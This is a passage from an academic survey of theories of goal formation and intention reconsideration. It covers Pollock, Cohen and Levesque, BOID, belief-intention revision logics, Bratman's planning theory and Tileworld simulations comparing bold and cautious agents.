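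The comparison describes Nadia's experience better than the other theories do. It also makes her look less irrational, since nobody is irrational for seeing the stick as bent. She would go wrong only if she trusted the appearance and applied for the job. But the comparison may be too generous to her. The stick still looks bent however much she thinks about it, whereas many desires fade when people learn more, and it seems fair to expect a desire to fade if it can.

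### From verdicts to predictions

Imagined cases are a good way to decide which changes of desire to count as rational. An imagined person who is squeamish about tripe is enough to show that a desire can fail Brandt's test for a bad reason, because we can assess a definition by working out its consequences and judging whether they are acceptable.

But Hume's claim that passions yield as soon as people see their mistake is also a prediction. Pollock's examples of compulsion assume that some desires persist, and Brandt relied on reports that repeated exposure to facts can change what patients want. The example of Nadia can't help settle these questions, because her desire survives her year of training only by stipulation. Testing whether real desires persist in this way would require giving people what they want, checking that they know they dislike it, and seeing whether they still try to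 get it.

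## Formal models of how beliefs generate and cancel goals

Pollock thought an agent should lose its desire for a goal it judges unsuitable, but what this requires depends on what "unsuitable" means. A formal model replaces such words with exact rules, so anyone can work out what an agent following those rules would do. Computer scientists have built such models since about 1990, mostly for software agents and robots. The models can show that a sensible-sounding rule has absurd results, but they can't establish how people form goals.

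### When to drop a goal

The best-known rule for dropping goals comes from Cohen and Levesque (1990), in *Intention is choice with commitment*. They define a persistent goal as something that the agent believes is not yet true and wants to make true, and that it keeps as a goal until it believes it has achieved the goal or never will. In a more relaxed version, the agent holds the goal for a particular reason and may also drop it if it comes to believe that the reason no longer applies. Rao and Georgeff (1991), in *Modeling Rational Agents within a BDI-Architecture*, call the first kind of agent "fanatically committed" and describe the second as having a "relativized commitment".

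If Nadia is fanatically committed, she must carry on even though she knows she would hate being a barrister, because she isn't one yet and could still become one. If she has the goal only because she expects to enjoy the career, she may give it up after her miserable year. Pollock's test therefore fits into the relaxed version as one possible reason for having a goal. But Cohen and Levesque don't say which reasons a goal should depend on, and *Intention as Commitment toward Time* (van Zee, Doder and colleagues, 2020) also criticises this omission.

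The relaxed version is also weaker than Pollock's rule. An agent must drop a goal it believes it has achieved, since a persistent goal is by definition something the agent believes is not yet true. It must also drop a goal it believes is impossible, since Cohen and Levesque's agents choose only among futures they consider possible. But when the reason for a goal no longer holds, the agent may drop the goal but doesn't have to. Nadia could learn that she would hate the career and still keep the goal without breaking any rule.

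Cohen and Levesque define intentions in terms of persistent goals, and the definition is so complicated that one textbook called their approach "the road to hell". Van Zee and colleagues report that none of the later logics in this tradition adopted the definition. The conditions for dropping a persistent goal have lasted much better.

### Rules that create desires

The simplest way to give an agent goals is to write rules of the form "if you believe this, want that". Pollock's optative dispositions would take this form if written down. Each rule is a default, but different rules can produce incompatible goals.

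Jan Broersen and colleagues designed the BOID architecture to deal with such conflicts. The name stands for beliefs, obligations, intentions and desires, and the agent has a set of if-then rules for each. The aim was to arrive at goals that an ordinary planning program could then pursue, according to *BOID* (Pandžić, Broersen and Aarts, 2022).

The agent starts with what it has observed. It looks for the highest-ranked rule whose "if" part it accepts and whose "then" part is new and doesn't contradict anything it accepts. It adds the "then" part to what it accepts and searches the ranking again from the top, stopping when no rule qualifies.

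Suppose Omar is a nurse. His friend's band is playing tonight, and a colleague who was due to work this evening is ill. He has four rules:

| Kind of rule | If | Then |
|---|---|---|
| Belief | Omar covers the shift | He doesn't go to the concert |
| Belief | Omar goes to the concert | He doesn't cover the shift |
| Obligation | A colleague is ill | Cover the shift |
| Desire | The band is playing | Go to the concert |

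If Omar ranks beliefs first, obligations second and desires third, he is a "social" agent in BOID's terms. Neither belief rule applies at the start, so he uses the obligation and adopts the goal of covering the shift. The first belief rule now applies, and he concludes that he won't go to the concert. The desire rule contradicts this, so he skips it. If he ranks desires above obligations instead, he is a "selfish" agent. He then adopts the goal of going to the concert, concludes that he won't cover the shift, and skips the obligation.

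Now suppose the selfish Omar hears that the singer has lost her voice, and he believes that if she has, there will be no concert for him to go to. He applies this belief rule before his desire, so he concludes that he won't be going. This cancels his goal of going to the concert, and since that goal no longer blocks his obligation, he adopts the goal of covering the shift.

This works because Omar ranks beliefs above desires, which makes him realistic. A wishful Omar, who ranked desires first, would adopt the concert as his goal before considering the singer's voice. He would then skip the belief that there is no concert, because it contradicts his goal, and go to the hall anyway.

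A stable agent ranks intentions above desires. *The role of goals in belief selection* (2009) illustrates this with an example from Thomason, in which someone who would like a nap but intends to catch a plane gives up the nap.

But ranking rules by kind is crude. The selfish Omar would abandon his ward for any concert, even one he expected to be mediocre. Thomason describes a diner who craves dessert but has resolved to eat less. A stable agent in her place would refuse dessert even at her own wedding. The designer can rank individual rules instead, but must then decide in advance how every desire compares with every obligation.

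A designer can also easily leave out a rule that seems too obvious to state. The two belief rules in the table express the same fact, that Omar can't be in both places. If the designer included only the first, the selfish Omar would adopt the concert as a goal and then the shift as well. The procedure only runs rules forwards, so he would never reason from going to the concert to missing the shift. He would then skip the conclusion that he can't go to the concert, because it contradicts a goal he already has.

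### Desires as strong as their support

Omar either accepts that the band is playing or doesn't. Da Costa Pereira and Tettamanzi, in *Goal Generation with Relevant and Trusted Beliefs*, object that this is unrealistic, because beliefs differ in how relevant they are and in how far the agent trusts their sources. In their approach beliefs come in degrees from 0 to 1, and so do the desires that depend on them. A rule is as strong as its least certain condition, and a desire is as strong as the strongest rule supporting it:

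strength of desire = max over rules (min over the rule's conditions (degree of belief)).

Suppose Omar wants to go to the concert if the band is playing and there are tickets left. He read on the venue's website that the band is playing, which he believes to degree 0.9, but he heard about the tickets from a stranger, whom he trusts only to degree 0.4. This rule gives his desire a strength of 0.4. He also wants to go if his friend would be hurt by his absence, which he believes to degree 0.6, and this raises the strength of his desire to 0.6. If she then tells him that she wouldn't mind, and his belief that she would be hurt falls to 0.1, his desire drops back to 0.4. In an all-or-nothing model, the desire would either have stayed the same or vanished.

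Using the weakest condition means the agent doesn't have to estimate probabilities, but it makes a goal with many conditions look more achievable than it is. If a goal depends on ten conditions, each believed to degree 0.9, the desire has a strength of 0.9. If these were independent probabilities, the chance that all ten held would be only about 35 per cent.

The strength of a desire also shouldn't depend only on the strength of its support. Suppose Omar is almost sure that the kettle has boiled, which makes him want tea, and thinks it somewhat possible that he smells gas, which makes him want to check the cooker. If only support counted, he would make the tea first. Broome's objection to desire-as-belief applies here too.

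### The beliefs a goal needs

A goal also needs different beliefs at different points in its life. Paglieri and Castelfranchi (2006), in *The Role of Beliefs in Goal Dynamics*, list them in a talk that they developed into an article of the same name (2007). They describe four stages between a desire's first appearance and action:

| Stage | What the agent must believe | What the agent must not believe |
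|---|---|---|
| Activation | Something that triggers the goal, or that a condition built into it holds | |
| Evaluation | | That the goal is already achieved, will come about by itself, or is impossible |
| Deliberation | That it is valuable or urgent enough to come before its rivals | That it costs too much or is incompatible with a preferred goal |
| Checking | That some action would bring it about | That the agent lacks the skill, or that conditions are wrong |

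The evaluation stage includes Cohen and Levesque's two main reasons for dropping a goal, believing that it has been achieved and believing that it is impossible. It adds a third, believing that the goal will come about without the agent's help. For example, someone who wants the snow off her drive can drop the goal when she hears that a thaw is coming.

Goals can be incompatible in several ways. Two goals may be impossible to achieve together, such as winning a match and letting one's daughter win it. There may not be enough time or money for both. Or they may be two means to the same end, which makes one of them unnecessary. If Joan's brother offers her a lift to the sea, she can drop the goal of buying a bus ticket, even though she could buy the ticket and still accept the lift.

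The conditions in the right-hand column suit an agent with limited resources, because Joan can consider a goal without first proving that it's possible. She only has to lack the belief that it's impossible. The list also helps explain why someone isn't pursuing a goal. Of two people who don't apply for a job, one may never have thought of it and the other may be convinced that she isn't qualified. An advertisement might be enough to get the first person to apply, but the second needs evidence that she is qualified.

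Paglieri and Castelfranchi use these stages to define intention. Joan intends to see the sea this afternoon only if she has chosen that goal, has chosen to take the bus, and believes that the bus will get her there. They call intentions "mental molecules" built out of goals and beliefs, whereas Bratman treated intentions as basic states of mind.

Their boldest claim is that agents capable of reasoning can't activate or pursue any goal without a supporting belief. This conflicts with Pollock's view that hunger can produce a desire in an agent with no relevant beliefs. Paglieri and Castelfranchi leave open how emotional arousal activates goals. They also doubt that the stages always come in this order, since people sometimes plan before they choose. Joan, for example, might well check the bus times before deciding to go to the sea. Boella (2002), in *Decision Theoretic Planning and the Bounded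 Rationality of BDI Agents*, goes further and holds that an agent has to examine the means to a goal before it can intend it.

### Revising beliefs and intentions together

The rule that an agent should drop a goal once it believes the goal has been achieved can fail badly. Van Zee and colleagues retell a story by the computer scientist Drew McDermott, in which Dudley finds Nell tied to a railway track with a train approaching. He makes a plan to free her and, since he expects it to work, concludes that she will be safe. But if she will be safe, he has no reason to free her, so he deletes the plan. He then concludes that she is in danger again, so he makes the plan again, and the cycle repeats until the train arrives.

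The usual solution is to separate beliefs that depend on the agent's intentions (weak beliefs) from those that don't (strong beliefs). Dudley's belief that Nell will be safe is weak, because it depends on his plan. If he uses only strong beliefs to decide whether the plan is necessary, he keeps it.

Yoav Shoham proposed in 2009 that an agent should store its beliefs and intentions in two linked databases, and in 2010 he, Thomas Icard and Eric Pacuit turned the idea into a logic. In a later version by van Zee and colleagues, the main condition, which they call coherence, is that the agent's beliefs must not rule out performing all its intended actions together. For example, a household robot may intend to cook for guests before it knows whether they are coming. If it learns that they aren't, it must drop that intention and any others that depended on it.

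This condition was hard to state correctly. Van Zee and Doder (2016), in *AGM-Style Revision of Beliefs and Intentions from a Database Perspective*, imagine a researcher who intends to go to a workshop and then a conference, but has enough money for only one. Before she has spent anything she can afford either, so her intentions pass the 2010 test, which checks the conditions for each action separately. Van Zee and Doder fix this by giving conditions for whole sequences of actions, such as having enough money for the workshop and then the conference. They also found a case in which an agent could pass the original test even though its intentions and beliefs together led to a contradiction.

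The condition specifies when an agent has to change its intentions, but not which ones it should give up. Van Zee and colleagues give one possible procedure. Bobby intends to buy food and then cleaning equipment, and ranks the possibilities from most to least plausible:

| Rank | What Bobby can afford |
|---|---|
| 0 | Both |
| 1 | Either one, but not both |
| 2 | Only the cheaper one |
| 3 | Neither |

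At first Bobby believes it can afford both the food and the equipment. When it learns that it can't, it adopts the most plausible remaining possibility, that it can afford either one but not both. It then goes through its old intentions from earliest to latest, keeping each one that is compatible with its new beliefs and the intentions it has already kept. The food comes first, so Bobby keeps that intention and drops the one to buy equipment.

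The change of belief is sensible, but the change of intention is arbitrary. If Bobby had intended to buy crisps at nine and collect someone's insulin at ten, it would keep the intention to buy crisps and drop the other. Van Zee and colleagues present the procedure only as one that satisfies their general requirements. Those requirements also allow better choices, but none of them concerns how much an intention matters. Van Zee and colleagues also point out that Bobby could coherently intend to buy both items, because it could rob a bank between the two purchases. If there were no other way to get the money, the database might even imply that Bobby will rob the bank.

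Motamed, Alechina and colleagues (2026), in *Rational Revision of Group Intentions*, extend this approach to groups. In one example, Alice and Bob need to write a proof and an introduction for an article, then discuss it together before submitting it. Their intentions are weakly coherent if some joint course of action would fulfil all of them. They are strongly coherent if each person, and the pair together, can also guarantee their own intentions whatever anyone else does. If Bob individually intends to write the introduction and then have the discussion, the intentions are only weakly coherent, because he can't make Alice write the proof. If both intend to begin with the introduction, so that nobody writes the proof in time, their intentions aren't even weakly coherent.

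Groups can also face ties. Suppose Alice and Bob each intend to do a certain task, and then agree that exactly one of them should do it. One has to drop the intention, but there may be no reason to prefer that it be Alice or Bob. Motamed and colleagues' procedure then returns both solutions instead of picking one.

This partly answers Hitchcock's complaint that Pollock's agent can't belong to a group, since the club's intention to mend its roof would have its own entry. But the model doesn't explain why the treasurer should care about that intention.

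### Where the rules come from

In nearly all these models, much of goal formation happens outside the model. In Omar's model, desires come from rules that a designer wrote. Shoham's databases receive intentions from a planner whose workings he doesn't specify. Boella complains that Cohen and Levesque provide "no clue" about how an agent selects goals from its desires, but his own planner also takes its goals as given. He notes that some come from other agents or from social norms rather than the agent's own preferences. Pandžić and colleagues try to make more of the process explicit by adding abduction, or reasoning from an outcome back to what would explain it.

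The models are much more useful for understanding how beliefs should change goals than where goals come from, and even for changes in goals they cover a limited range of cases. Thomason wanted a single theory to cover everything from ordering dinner to playing football. In 2016 he concluded that nobody yet had an adequate logic of practical reasoning, though he thought the materials for one were available.

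### Whether a limited agent could use them

The models differ greatly in how much computation they require. BOID's procedure needs little computation if each rule has a simple conclusion. With 1,000 rules, the agent goes through the list at most about 1,000 times, making roughly a million checks. A definition that refers to every possible state of the world is impractical to apply directly because there are far too many states. Da Costa Pereira and Tettamanzi (2014), in *Syntactic Possibilistic Goal Generation*, therefore developed equivalent procedures for their graded model that work on the statements the agent has stored.

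Checking coherence can take a lot of computation because the agent has to consider what it might do between its intended actions. Suppose Bobby has twenty possible actions and its two intentions leave five free steps between them. Bobby could then fill the gap in 20^5, or 3.2 million, ways. Van Zee and Doder acknowledge this drawback and suggest stating the conditions for the two intended actions directly, with their times. That would shorten the check, but Bobby would have to know those conditions already.

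Van Zee and colleagues proved that a program can always settle questions in their logic in a finite time, and Motamed and colleagues give a similar argument for their own logic. But that time may be far too long for a robot that has to reach the shop before it closes, and Motamed and colleagues leave the question of speed to others.

Boella is surprised that these models have so little connection with formal work on bounded rationality, given that Bratman introduced intentions partly to help limited agents. He proposes that an intention is the plan an agent has when more planning stops being worthwhile. Suppose Joan's best rough plan is worth between 4 and 10, and she judges such ranges by their midpoint, which is 7. Another ten minutes of thought would narrow the range to between 5 and 9, but the delay would lower the plan's value by 1, so the midpoint would fall to 6. She should therefore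 stop planning and act on the rough plan. This explains why a limited agent would commit to an incomplete plan, but it requires Joan to estimate what further thought would achieve. Simon raised the same objection to Stigler.

Boella also thinks that requiring all of an agent's goals to be consistent from the start would use too much of the agent's limited resources. Joan can want to see the sea and visit her brother without first working out whether she has time for both, because she will find out when she plans the afternoon.

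The coherence condition requires only that an agent *not* believe its intentions are jointly impossible. This is still hard for a limited agent to meet, because van Zee and colleagues count everything that follows from an agent's beliefs as something it believes. If Joan's beliefs about bus times, her bank balance and her promises together imply that she can't do everything she intends, she is incoherent, even if it would take her a week to work this out. Counting only the conclusions she has drawn would make the condition too easy to meet, because she could stay coherent by never comparing her plans with her bank balance. A standard for limited agents also needs to specify how hard they should look for conflicts among their goals, which these models don't do.

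## Keeping or reconsidering a plan: the theory and its simulation tests

An agent that kept checking its goals for conflicts, or kept looking for better ones, would have no time left to pursue them. Bratman argues in *Planning and the Stability of Intention* (1992) that plans let an agent treat most of these questions as settled. He gives two reasons why people form intentions about the future instead of deciding everything when the time comes. Deliberation takes time, so it helps to do some of it in advance, and people need to coordinate with each other and with their own later activities.

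### How a plan saves thinking

Bratman's example is his own intention to fly home to San Francisco on Sunday evening. It gives him the definite problem of how to get from his hotel to the airport. It also combines with his other plans to rule out some solutions. He can't take the afternoon limousine because he has arranged to meet an old friend then. That leaves a taxi or a bus, so he only has to weigh speed and convenience against cost.

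When Joan settles two of her five free hours, she cuts her possible afternoons from 3.2 million to 20³, or 8,000. If she reopened those two hours whenever she thought about the other three, she would have all 3.2 million to consider again. Plans therefore save thinking only if they are fairly stable.

Plans also work better if they are partial. Someone who plans to buy a book can leave open whether to pay by card or in cash. If she then decides to spend all her cash on lunch, the two plans are still compatible. If she had already decided to pay for the book in cash, she would have to change one of the plans.

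According to Bratman, an intention determines which options an agent considers. He thinks intentions should play this role because agents who plan this way satisfy more of their rational desires overall. He doesn't think an intention is an extra reason for doing the intended thing, since deciding to see a play, for example, doesn't make the play any better.

The philosopher Donald Davidson compared an intention to an interim report on what seems best given what the agent now knows. On that view, an agent who turns out to be wrong about her situation has no general reason to stick to what she intended. Bratman thinks the comparison is misleading. He argues that it is often reasonable for an agent to carry out an intention that she would reasonably have dropped if she had reconsidered it.

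### The filter and its override

In *Plans and Resource-Bounded Practical Reasoning* (1988), Bratman, Israel and Pollack turned the theory into a design for an artificial agent. (Martha Pollack, a computer scientist, is not the philosopher John Pollock.) The agent stores its beliefs, its desires, the plans it has adopted, and a library of recipes for achieving various goals.

Options come from a means-end reasoner and an opportunity analyser. The means-end reasoner proposes ways to fill in plans the agent already has. For example, if the agent intends to read a book, the reasoner might propose getting it from the library or the bookshop. The opportunity analyser proposes options when the agent notices a change in its surroundings, which may be a chance to satisfy a desire or a threat to avoid.

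Each option then goes through a compatibility filter, which drops it if it conflicts with the agent's plans. The agent compares the remaining options and adds the one it chooses to its plans as a new intention. Meanwhile, a filter override checks the options against conditions that the designer considers important enough to justify an interruption. If an incompatible option meets one of these conditions, the agent reopens the intention that conflicts with it and deliberates about both. It may still keep the original intention. An intention is therefore a default, and the override determines which conflicting options can make the agent reconsider it.

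The filter must take much less computation than deliberation to be worth having. Bratman and colleagues suggest that it could check only for simple conflicts, such as two activities that overlap in time or place. They also accept that it may make mistakes, which is more realistic for a limited agent than requiring full coherence. A "leaky" filter lets through some options that conflict with the agent's plans, and a "clogged" one blocks some that don't.

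When the agent learns that a plan can't succeed, it has to give it up. If the plan was a means to something else the agent intends, the means-end reasoner looks for another means. If it wasn't, the desire that led to the plan may remain, and the agent may form a new plan when it gets the chance. The design thus explains how an old desire can lead to a new goal, but not where the desire came from.

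### When caution pays

Bratman and colleagues call an agent cautious when an incompatible option makes it reconsider its plan, and bold when it carries on regardless. They illustrate the difference with Rosie, an imaginary robot that repairs computer equipment. Rosie sets off to fix a broken screen, assumes that the picture tube has burnt out, and brings a new one. What it finds on arrival varies:

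| | Changing the plan would be worth the thinking | Changing the plan would not be worth the thinking |
|---|---|---|
| **Rosie reconsiders** | Someone had turned the contrast down | The old tube is repairable, but repairing it is only slightly better than replacing it |
| **Rosie carries on** | There is a slightly better spare tube, and comparing the two is easy | There is a slightly better spare tube, but comparing the two would hold up important work |

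Caution is worthwhile in the top left case, because turning up the contrast is far cheaper than replacing the tube. In the top right case, Rosie makes the better choice but would have done better overall by fitting the new tube without reconsidering. Caution is also not worthwhile if Rosie reconsiders and keeps its plan, for example because the old tube would soon break down again.

In both bottom cases, Rosie installs the worse tube. This is a mistake only in the bottom left case, since in the bottom right the better tube wouldn't make up for the delay. Bratman and colleagues conclude that an agent can be well designed even if it sometimes takes an option it would have rejected on reflection.

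Rosie can't know which case it is in without reconsidering, so the designer has to choose a policy for each type of discovery. Suppose that reconsidering takes five minutes. If one in five discoveries about an expensive tube leads to a change of plan that saves the equivalent of an hour, reconsidering saves an average of 12 minutes before subtracting the thinking time. Rosie should therefore always do it, although it will waste five minutes four times out of five. If one in ten spare tubes would save 20 minutes, the average saving is only two minutes, so Rosie should ignore spare tubes, although it will occasionally miss a net saving of 15 minutes. Adjusting the policy to prevent one kind of mistake will usually cause more of the other.

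### Spotting what deserves thought

No override could avoid both mistakes entirely. Bratman and colleagues point out that an agent that reconsidered only when doing so would lead to a worthwhile change might as well adopt the new option at once, because its override would already have done the deliberation. A useful override has to pick out options that deserve thought without much deliberation, and the 1988 design doesn't specify how.

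In *Intention Reconsideration in Artificial Agents* (2024), Cariani tries to fill this gap. He separates the question of when to reopen a decision from that of how to adjust other intentions once it has changed. Much of the formal work on Shoham's databases concerns the second question, as does Leask's thesis, *GROVE*, whose model takes account of the agent's preferences among the ways its plans might turn out. Such a model could keep Bobby from giving up someone's insulin to buy crisps, but the agent would still need a way to determine when to reconsider its plans.

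One natural proposal is to reconsider when a rival option is much more desirable than the current plan. Cariani objects that comparing how desirable options are overall is just what deliberation does, so this override would cost nearly as much as deliberation. He proposes comparing options on single dimensions that the agent can assess at almost no cost, such as price or distance. The agent reconsiders if, on at least one such dimension *i*,

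*d*ᵢ(rival) − *d*ᵢ(current plan) > *τ*ᵢ,

where *d*ᵢ measures how good an option is on that dimension and *τ*ᵢ is a threshold. Each dimension can have its own threshold. Cariani's example is someone who has booked a trip to New York to see a musical when one of her favourite artists announces a concert near her home. The appeal of the artist is obvious to her at once, so she reopens the question, and only then works out what to do about the hotel and the train tickets.

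The proposal does less well when the advantages are small but numerous. Suppose Joan is on her way to a play and passes posters for a string quartet and a jazz band. She can score all three at a glance on four dimensions, with higher numbers being better, and her threshold is 3 on each:

| | Play | Quartet | Jazz |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cheapness | 4 | 8 | 6 |
| Nearness | 5 | 5 | 7 |
| View from the seat | 7 | 1 | 9 |
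| Early finish | 5 | 5 | 7 |
| Total | 21 | 19 | 29 |

The quartet beats the play by 4 on cheapness, so Joan stops to consider it. If the total is a fair measure, she then decides to keep her plan and has wasted some time. The jazz beats the play in every respect, but only by 2 each time, so she walks past without considering it. Lowering her thresholds to 1 would make her consider the jazz, but it would also make her stop for many more options like the quartet.

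Joan could easily add up four numbers, but Cariani is mainly concerned with choices in which combining the considerations is hard, such as where to send one's children to school. Those choices involve many dimensions, which makes false alarms more likely. If a typical rival has a 5 per cent chance of passing the threshold on each of ten independent dimensions, it has about a 40 per cent chance of passing at least one. The thresholds would have to be high to limit false alarms, and the override would then miss more options like the jazz.

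Cariani's theory also has difficulty with goals that are new to the agent. The agent compares a rival only with an intention that answers the same question, such as "What shall I do this evening?" If no existing intention answers that question, the rival cannot trigger the override. Thomason's gardener is weeding when she sees smoke coming from her window, and she has no intention about fires. She will run for help only if the relevant question is a broad one that weeding also answers, such as "What shall I do now?" Cariani expects ordinary deliberation to take up new questions as they become relevant. But in his formal version, ordinary deliberation is limited to ways of carrying out what the agent already intends, so the formal version would need a source of new questions.

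His proposal still improves on comparing everything, and it makes clear what an override has to trade off. He calls for simulations to test how well it works compared with its rivals.

### Different standards for people and machines

People don't usually decide whether to reconsider a plan. Bratman thinks they rely on habits, which respond differently to different kinds of news. If Joan plans to see a play and learns that the theatre has closed, she has to reconsider. If she learns that the cast is even better than she thought, she doesn't need to. If the tickets cost more than she expected but she can still afford them, her habits determine whether she reconsiders.

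Bratman judges these habits by their long-term effects. A habit is reasonable if it can be expected to satisfy the person's rational desires well enough, and not reconsidering on a particular occasion is reasonable if it results from such a habit. The effects go beyond saving time. A friend who knows that Joan rarely cancels will be more willing to go out of his way to meet her for lunch. Someone starting a book can better justify the early sacrifices if she knows that she won't reconsider the whole project every time something goes wrong.

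This approach faces an objection that the philosopher J. J. C. Smart made to a similar theory in ethics. If the only reason to follow a rule is that it has good consequences, it seems superstitious to follow it when breaking it would clearly have better ones. Bratman accepts this for people who reflect on what they do. If it is obvious to Joan that she would gain by reconsidering, even allowing for the time and effort involved, she must reconsider unless she has some reason to distrust her judgement. Her habits determine whether she reconsiders only when the answer isn't obvious.

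A thought experiment by the philosopher Gregory Kavka makes the limits of this clearer. A billionaire offers you a million dollars if, at midnight, you intend to drink a toxin the following afternoon. The toxin will make you ill but won't kill you. In a version by Edward McClennen, a machine also checks whether you are capable of carrying out the plan. The money arrives in the morning, before you have to drink, so by the afternoon you have nothing to gain by drinking. If you are the kind of person who would then reconsider, the machine will detect this and you won't get the money.

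McClennen argues that you should be resolute, which means forming the intention and then drinking the toxin. People with this policy have an unpleasant afternoon but end up a million dollars richer. Bratman disagrees. When the afternoon comes, drinking would clearly do you no good, and he thinks a reflective person can't rationally ignore this.

But Bratman conjectures that a designer of artificial agents could reasonably side with McClennen. The designer wants the agent to do well over its lifetime and can build in whatever habits achieve this, even if they sometimes make it do something pointless. No one then has to justify a rule to herself while seeing that she would be better off breaking it. He concludes that the right standard of stability depends on whether one is advising a reflective agent or designing an efficient system.

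The conjecture seems right about simple machines, but only because they don't reflect. An artificial agent that could reason about its own reasoning, as Pollock wanted his to do, could ask why it should drink the toxin just as a person could.

### Tileworld

How often caution helps an agent depends on its surroundings, which a simulation can vary. *Introducing the Tileworld* (Pollack and Ringuette, 1990) describes a simulated world built for this purpose and reports the first experiments there with a version of the 1988 design. A single agent moves around a grid with obstacles, tiles and holes. Each hole is worth some number of points, which the agent earns by pushing in enough tiles to fill it, and its success is measured by its score. New holes appear as the agent works. The grid is a simplified version of an office in which a robot delivers messages.

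As Cariani explains, the agent can choose a hole in two ways. It can go for the most points, or it can estimate a hole's "likely value", which is roughly the number of points per step:

likely value = score ÷ (distance to the hole + 2 × the sum of the distances from the hole to each tile needed).

The distances to the tiles count double because the agent has to fetch each tile and push it back. Suppose one hole is worth 6 points, is five steps away and needs three tiles that are each two steps from it. Its likely value is 6 ÷ (5 + 12), or about 0.35. A second hole is worth 3 points, is two steps away and needs one tile that is two steps from it, so its likely value is 3 ÷ (2 + 4), or 0.5. An agent that chose by likely value would start with the second hole, whereas one that chose by points alone would start with the first.

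The override is simpler. The agent reconsiders if a new hole is worth over *v* points more than its current one. If *v* is 2 and the agent is filling a 5-point hole, an 8-point hole will make it reconsider but a 7-point hole won't. Raising *v* makes the agent bolder, and setting *v* to minus infinity makes it consider every new hole.

Cariani objects that this rule is too closely tied to the game. An agent might want to reach a target score as soon as possible and be only one point short. It is heading for a large hole when a small one opens nearby. Filling the small hole would be enough to reach the target, but under this rule the agent ignores it because it is worth fewer points.

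Pollack and Ringuette also recognised that an agent may not need a separate filter if deliberation is very simple. In Tileworld, deliberating can be as easy as calculating one fraction for each hole, so an override can't save much thinking. To test whether an override is worth having, the experimenter has to make thinking slow the agent down, for example by having it stand still while it plans.

### Bold and cautious agents as the world speeds up

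Kinny and Georgeff (1991), in *Commitment and Effectiveness of Situated Agents*, used a variant of Tileworld to compare agents that reconsider on a timetable. A cautious agent reconsiders at every tick of the clock, a bold agent only after completing its current plan, and an intermediate agent after a fixed number of ticks. Bold agents did better when the world changed slowly, and cautious agents did best when it changed very fast. (Cariani calls the bold agents "stubborn", since changing one's plans could just as well count as bold.)

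These agents are cruder than those of Bratman and colleagues because they reconsider on a fixed timetable, regardless of what has happened. An agent heading for a 7-point hole has little reason to reconsider when a 2-point hole appears, and more reason when the new hole is worth 9. But fixed timetables make it easy to see the effect of reconsidering more or less often.

Schut and Wooldridge, in *Principles of Intention Reconsideration* (2001), give detailed settings for a similar comparison. Their grid was 20 cells wide, and the agent filled a hole by reaching it. Every hole was worth 10 points. A new hole appeared every 60 to 240 time steps and lasted 240 to 960 steps. They ran 25 trials of 15,000 steps each, long enough for about 100 holes per trial. They measured an agent's effectiveness as its score divided by the highest possible score.

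They varied the world's dynamism (how fast it changes relative to the agent) from 1 to 80, and set the time needed to make a plan at 0, 1, 2 or 4 steps. When planning took no time, the bold agent did better than the cautious one up to a dynamism of about 28, and the cautious agent did better above that.

The settings may explain why the change came there. A hole lasts 600 steps of the world's time on average. At a dynamism of 28, the agent can make about 21 moves in that time, and it takes up to 19 to cross the grid from corner to corner. In a slower world, nearly every hole the agent sets out for will still be there when it arrives. At a dynamism of 80, the agent can make only seven or eight moves in that time, so a bold agent will often walk to a hole that has disappeared.

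The bold agent did better in a slow world even when planning took no time. This is harder to explain, because the agent can't have gained by saving planning time. Schut and Wooldridge say only that the result matches the intuition that one should stick to a plan if little is likely to change. Perhaps choosing a hole took time even when planning a route to it didn't, or perhaps the cautious agent lost points by turning aside for nearer holes while others expired.

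The cautious agent did worst when planning took four steps, because it replanned after every move. If nothing changed along the way, it would need 50 steps to reach a hole ten moves away, compared with 14 for the bold agent.

The comparison is also rather unfair to bold agents. Bratman requires agents to reconsider a plan they believe can't succeed, but the simulated bold agent never replans partway through, even when its hole has vanished. An agent that ignored new holes but noticed when its own had vanished would probably do much better in a fast-changing world.

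### Agents that choose when to reconsider

A designer who doesn't know how fast the world will change can't choose the right timetable in advance. Schut and Wooldridge therefore built an agent that decides for itself when to reconsider its plan. They took the idea from the computer scientists Stuart Russell and Eric Wefald, who treated deliberation as one more action an agent could perform. Deliberating is worthwhile if the expected improvement in the agent's next action is worth more than the time spent deliberating.

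Computing this exactly would be too hard, so the Tileworld agent uses a shortcut. It continues with its plan if

distance to its hole < average distance to all cells ÷ estimated number of new holes,

and otherwise deliberates. Suppose the average cell is ten steps away and the agent estimates that two holes have appeared since it last deliberated. The right-hand side is 5, so it carries on if its hole is three steps away and reconsiders if it is eight steps away. Nobody tells the agent where new holes have appeared. It estimates their number from how fast the world changes, which the experimenters do tell it.

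When planning took no time, this adaptive agent did better than the bold and cautious agents at every speed of change in the world. As planning took longer, its advantage over the bold agent shrank until the two were about equally effective. Schut and Wooldridge argue that the adaptive agent was still better because it made far fewer moves. This would matter for a robot with a small battery, but in Tileworld a move uses up only time, which the score already reflects.

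They also measured how much of each plan the agent carried out before replanning. It carried out less when the world changed faster and, more surprisingly, when planning took longer. Schut and Wooldridge explain that more can happen during a longer planning period, so the agent has more reason to reconsider its plan.

But a limited agent should presumably also think less often when thinking costs more. Their general theory subtracts the cost of deliberating from its benefit, but the shortcut leaves this cost out. Slow planning therefore affects the agent only by making it expect more new holes, which makes it reconsider more. This may be part of why it lost its advantage. Cariani adds that the shortcut includes only two of the many factors that affect whether deliberation is worthwhile and omits, for example, how close the new holes are.

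Another approach, which Schut and Wooldridge credit to Manuela Veloso and colleagues, is to watch the features of the world that the plan depends on and replan when one of them changes. Joan could watch the bus times and the weather and ignore everything else. She would catch many threats to her plan with little effort, but someone has to work out which features matter for each kind of task. She would also miss a better option that didn't interfere with her plan, such as the jazz.

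In a later project, *Intention Reconsideration as Metareasoning* (2015), van Zee and Icard put an agent in a changing Tileworld where it could either act on its current policy or stop to compute a new one. The agent had to learn when to do each, given the characteristics of its world. This is closer to the situation of a real agent, which has to learn from experience how much thinking is worthwhile.

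### Goals that come with points attached

Simplified worlds give up realism for control. Hanks, Pollack and Cohen (1993) discuss the problems with this tradeoff in *Benchmarks, Test Beds, Controlled Experimentation, and the Design of Agent Architectures*. In a grid, an experimenter can change the speed of the world while holding everything else fixed, run the same agent many times, and calculate the highest possible score. Experimenters can rarely do any of these things outside a simulation.

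The experiments show fairly convincingly that no single degree of persistence is best everywhere, but not how persistent a person should be. The figure of 28 depends on the size of the grid and how long the holes last. The general result still affects how one should judge real agents. Someone who sticks to a plan after better options have appeared may have a habit that suits a world that changes more slowly, or may be avoiding deliberation that would take more effort than it was worth. A study has to rule out both possibilities to show that people persist too long.

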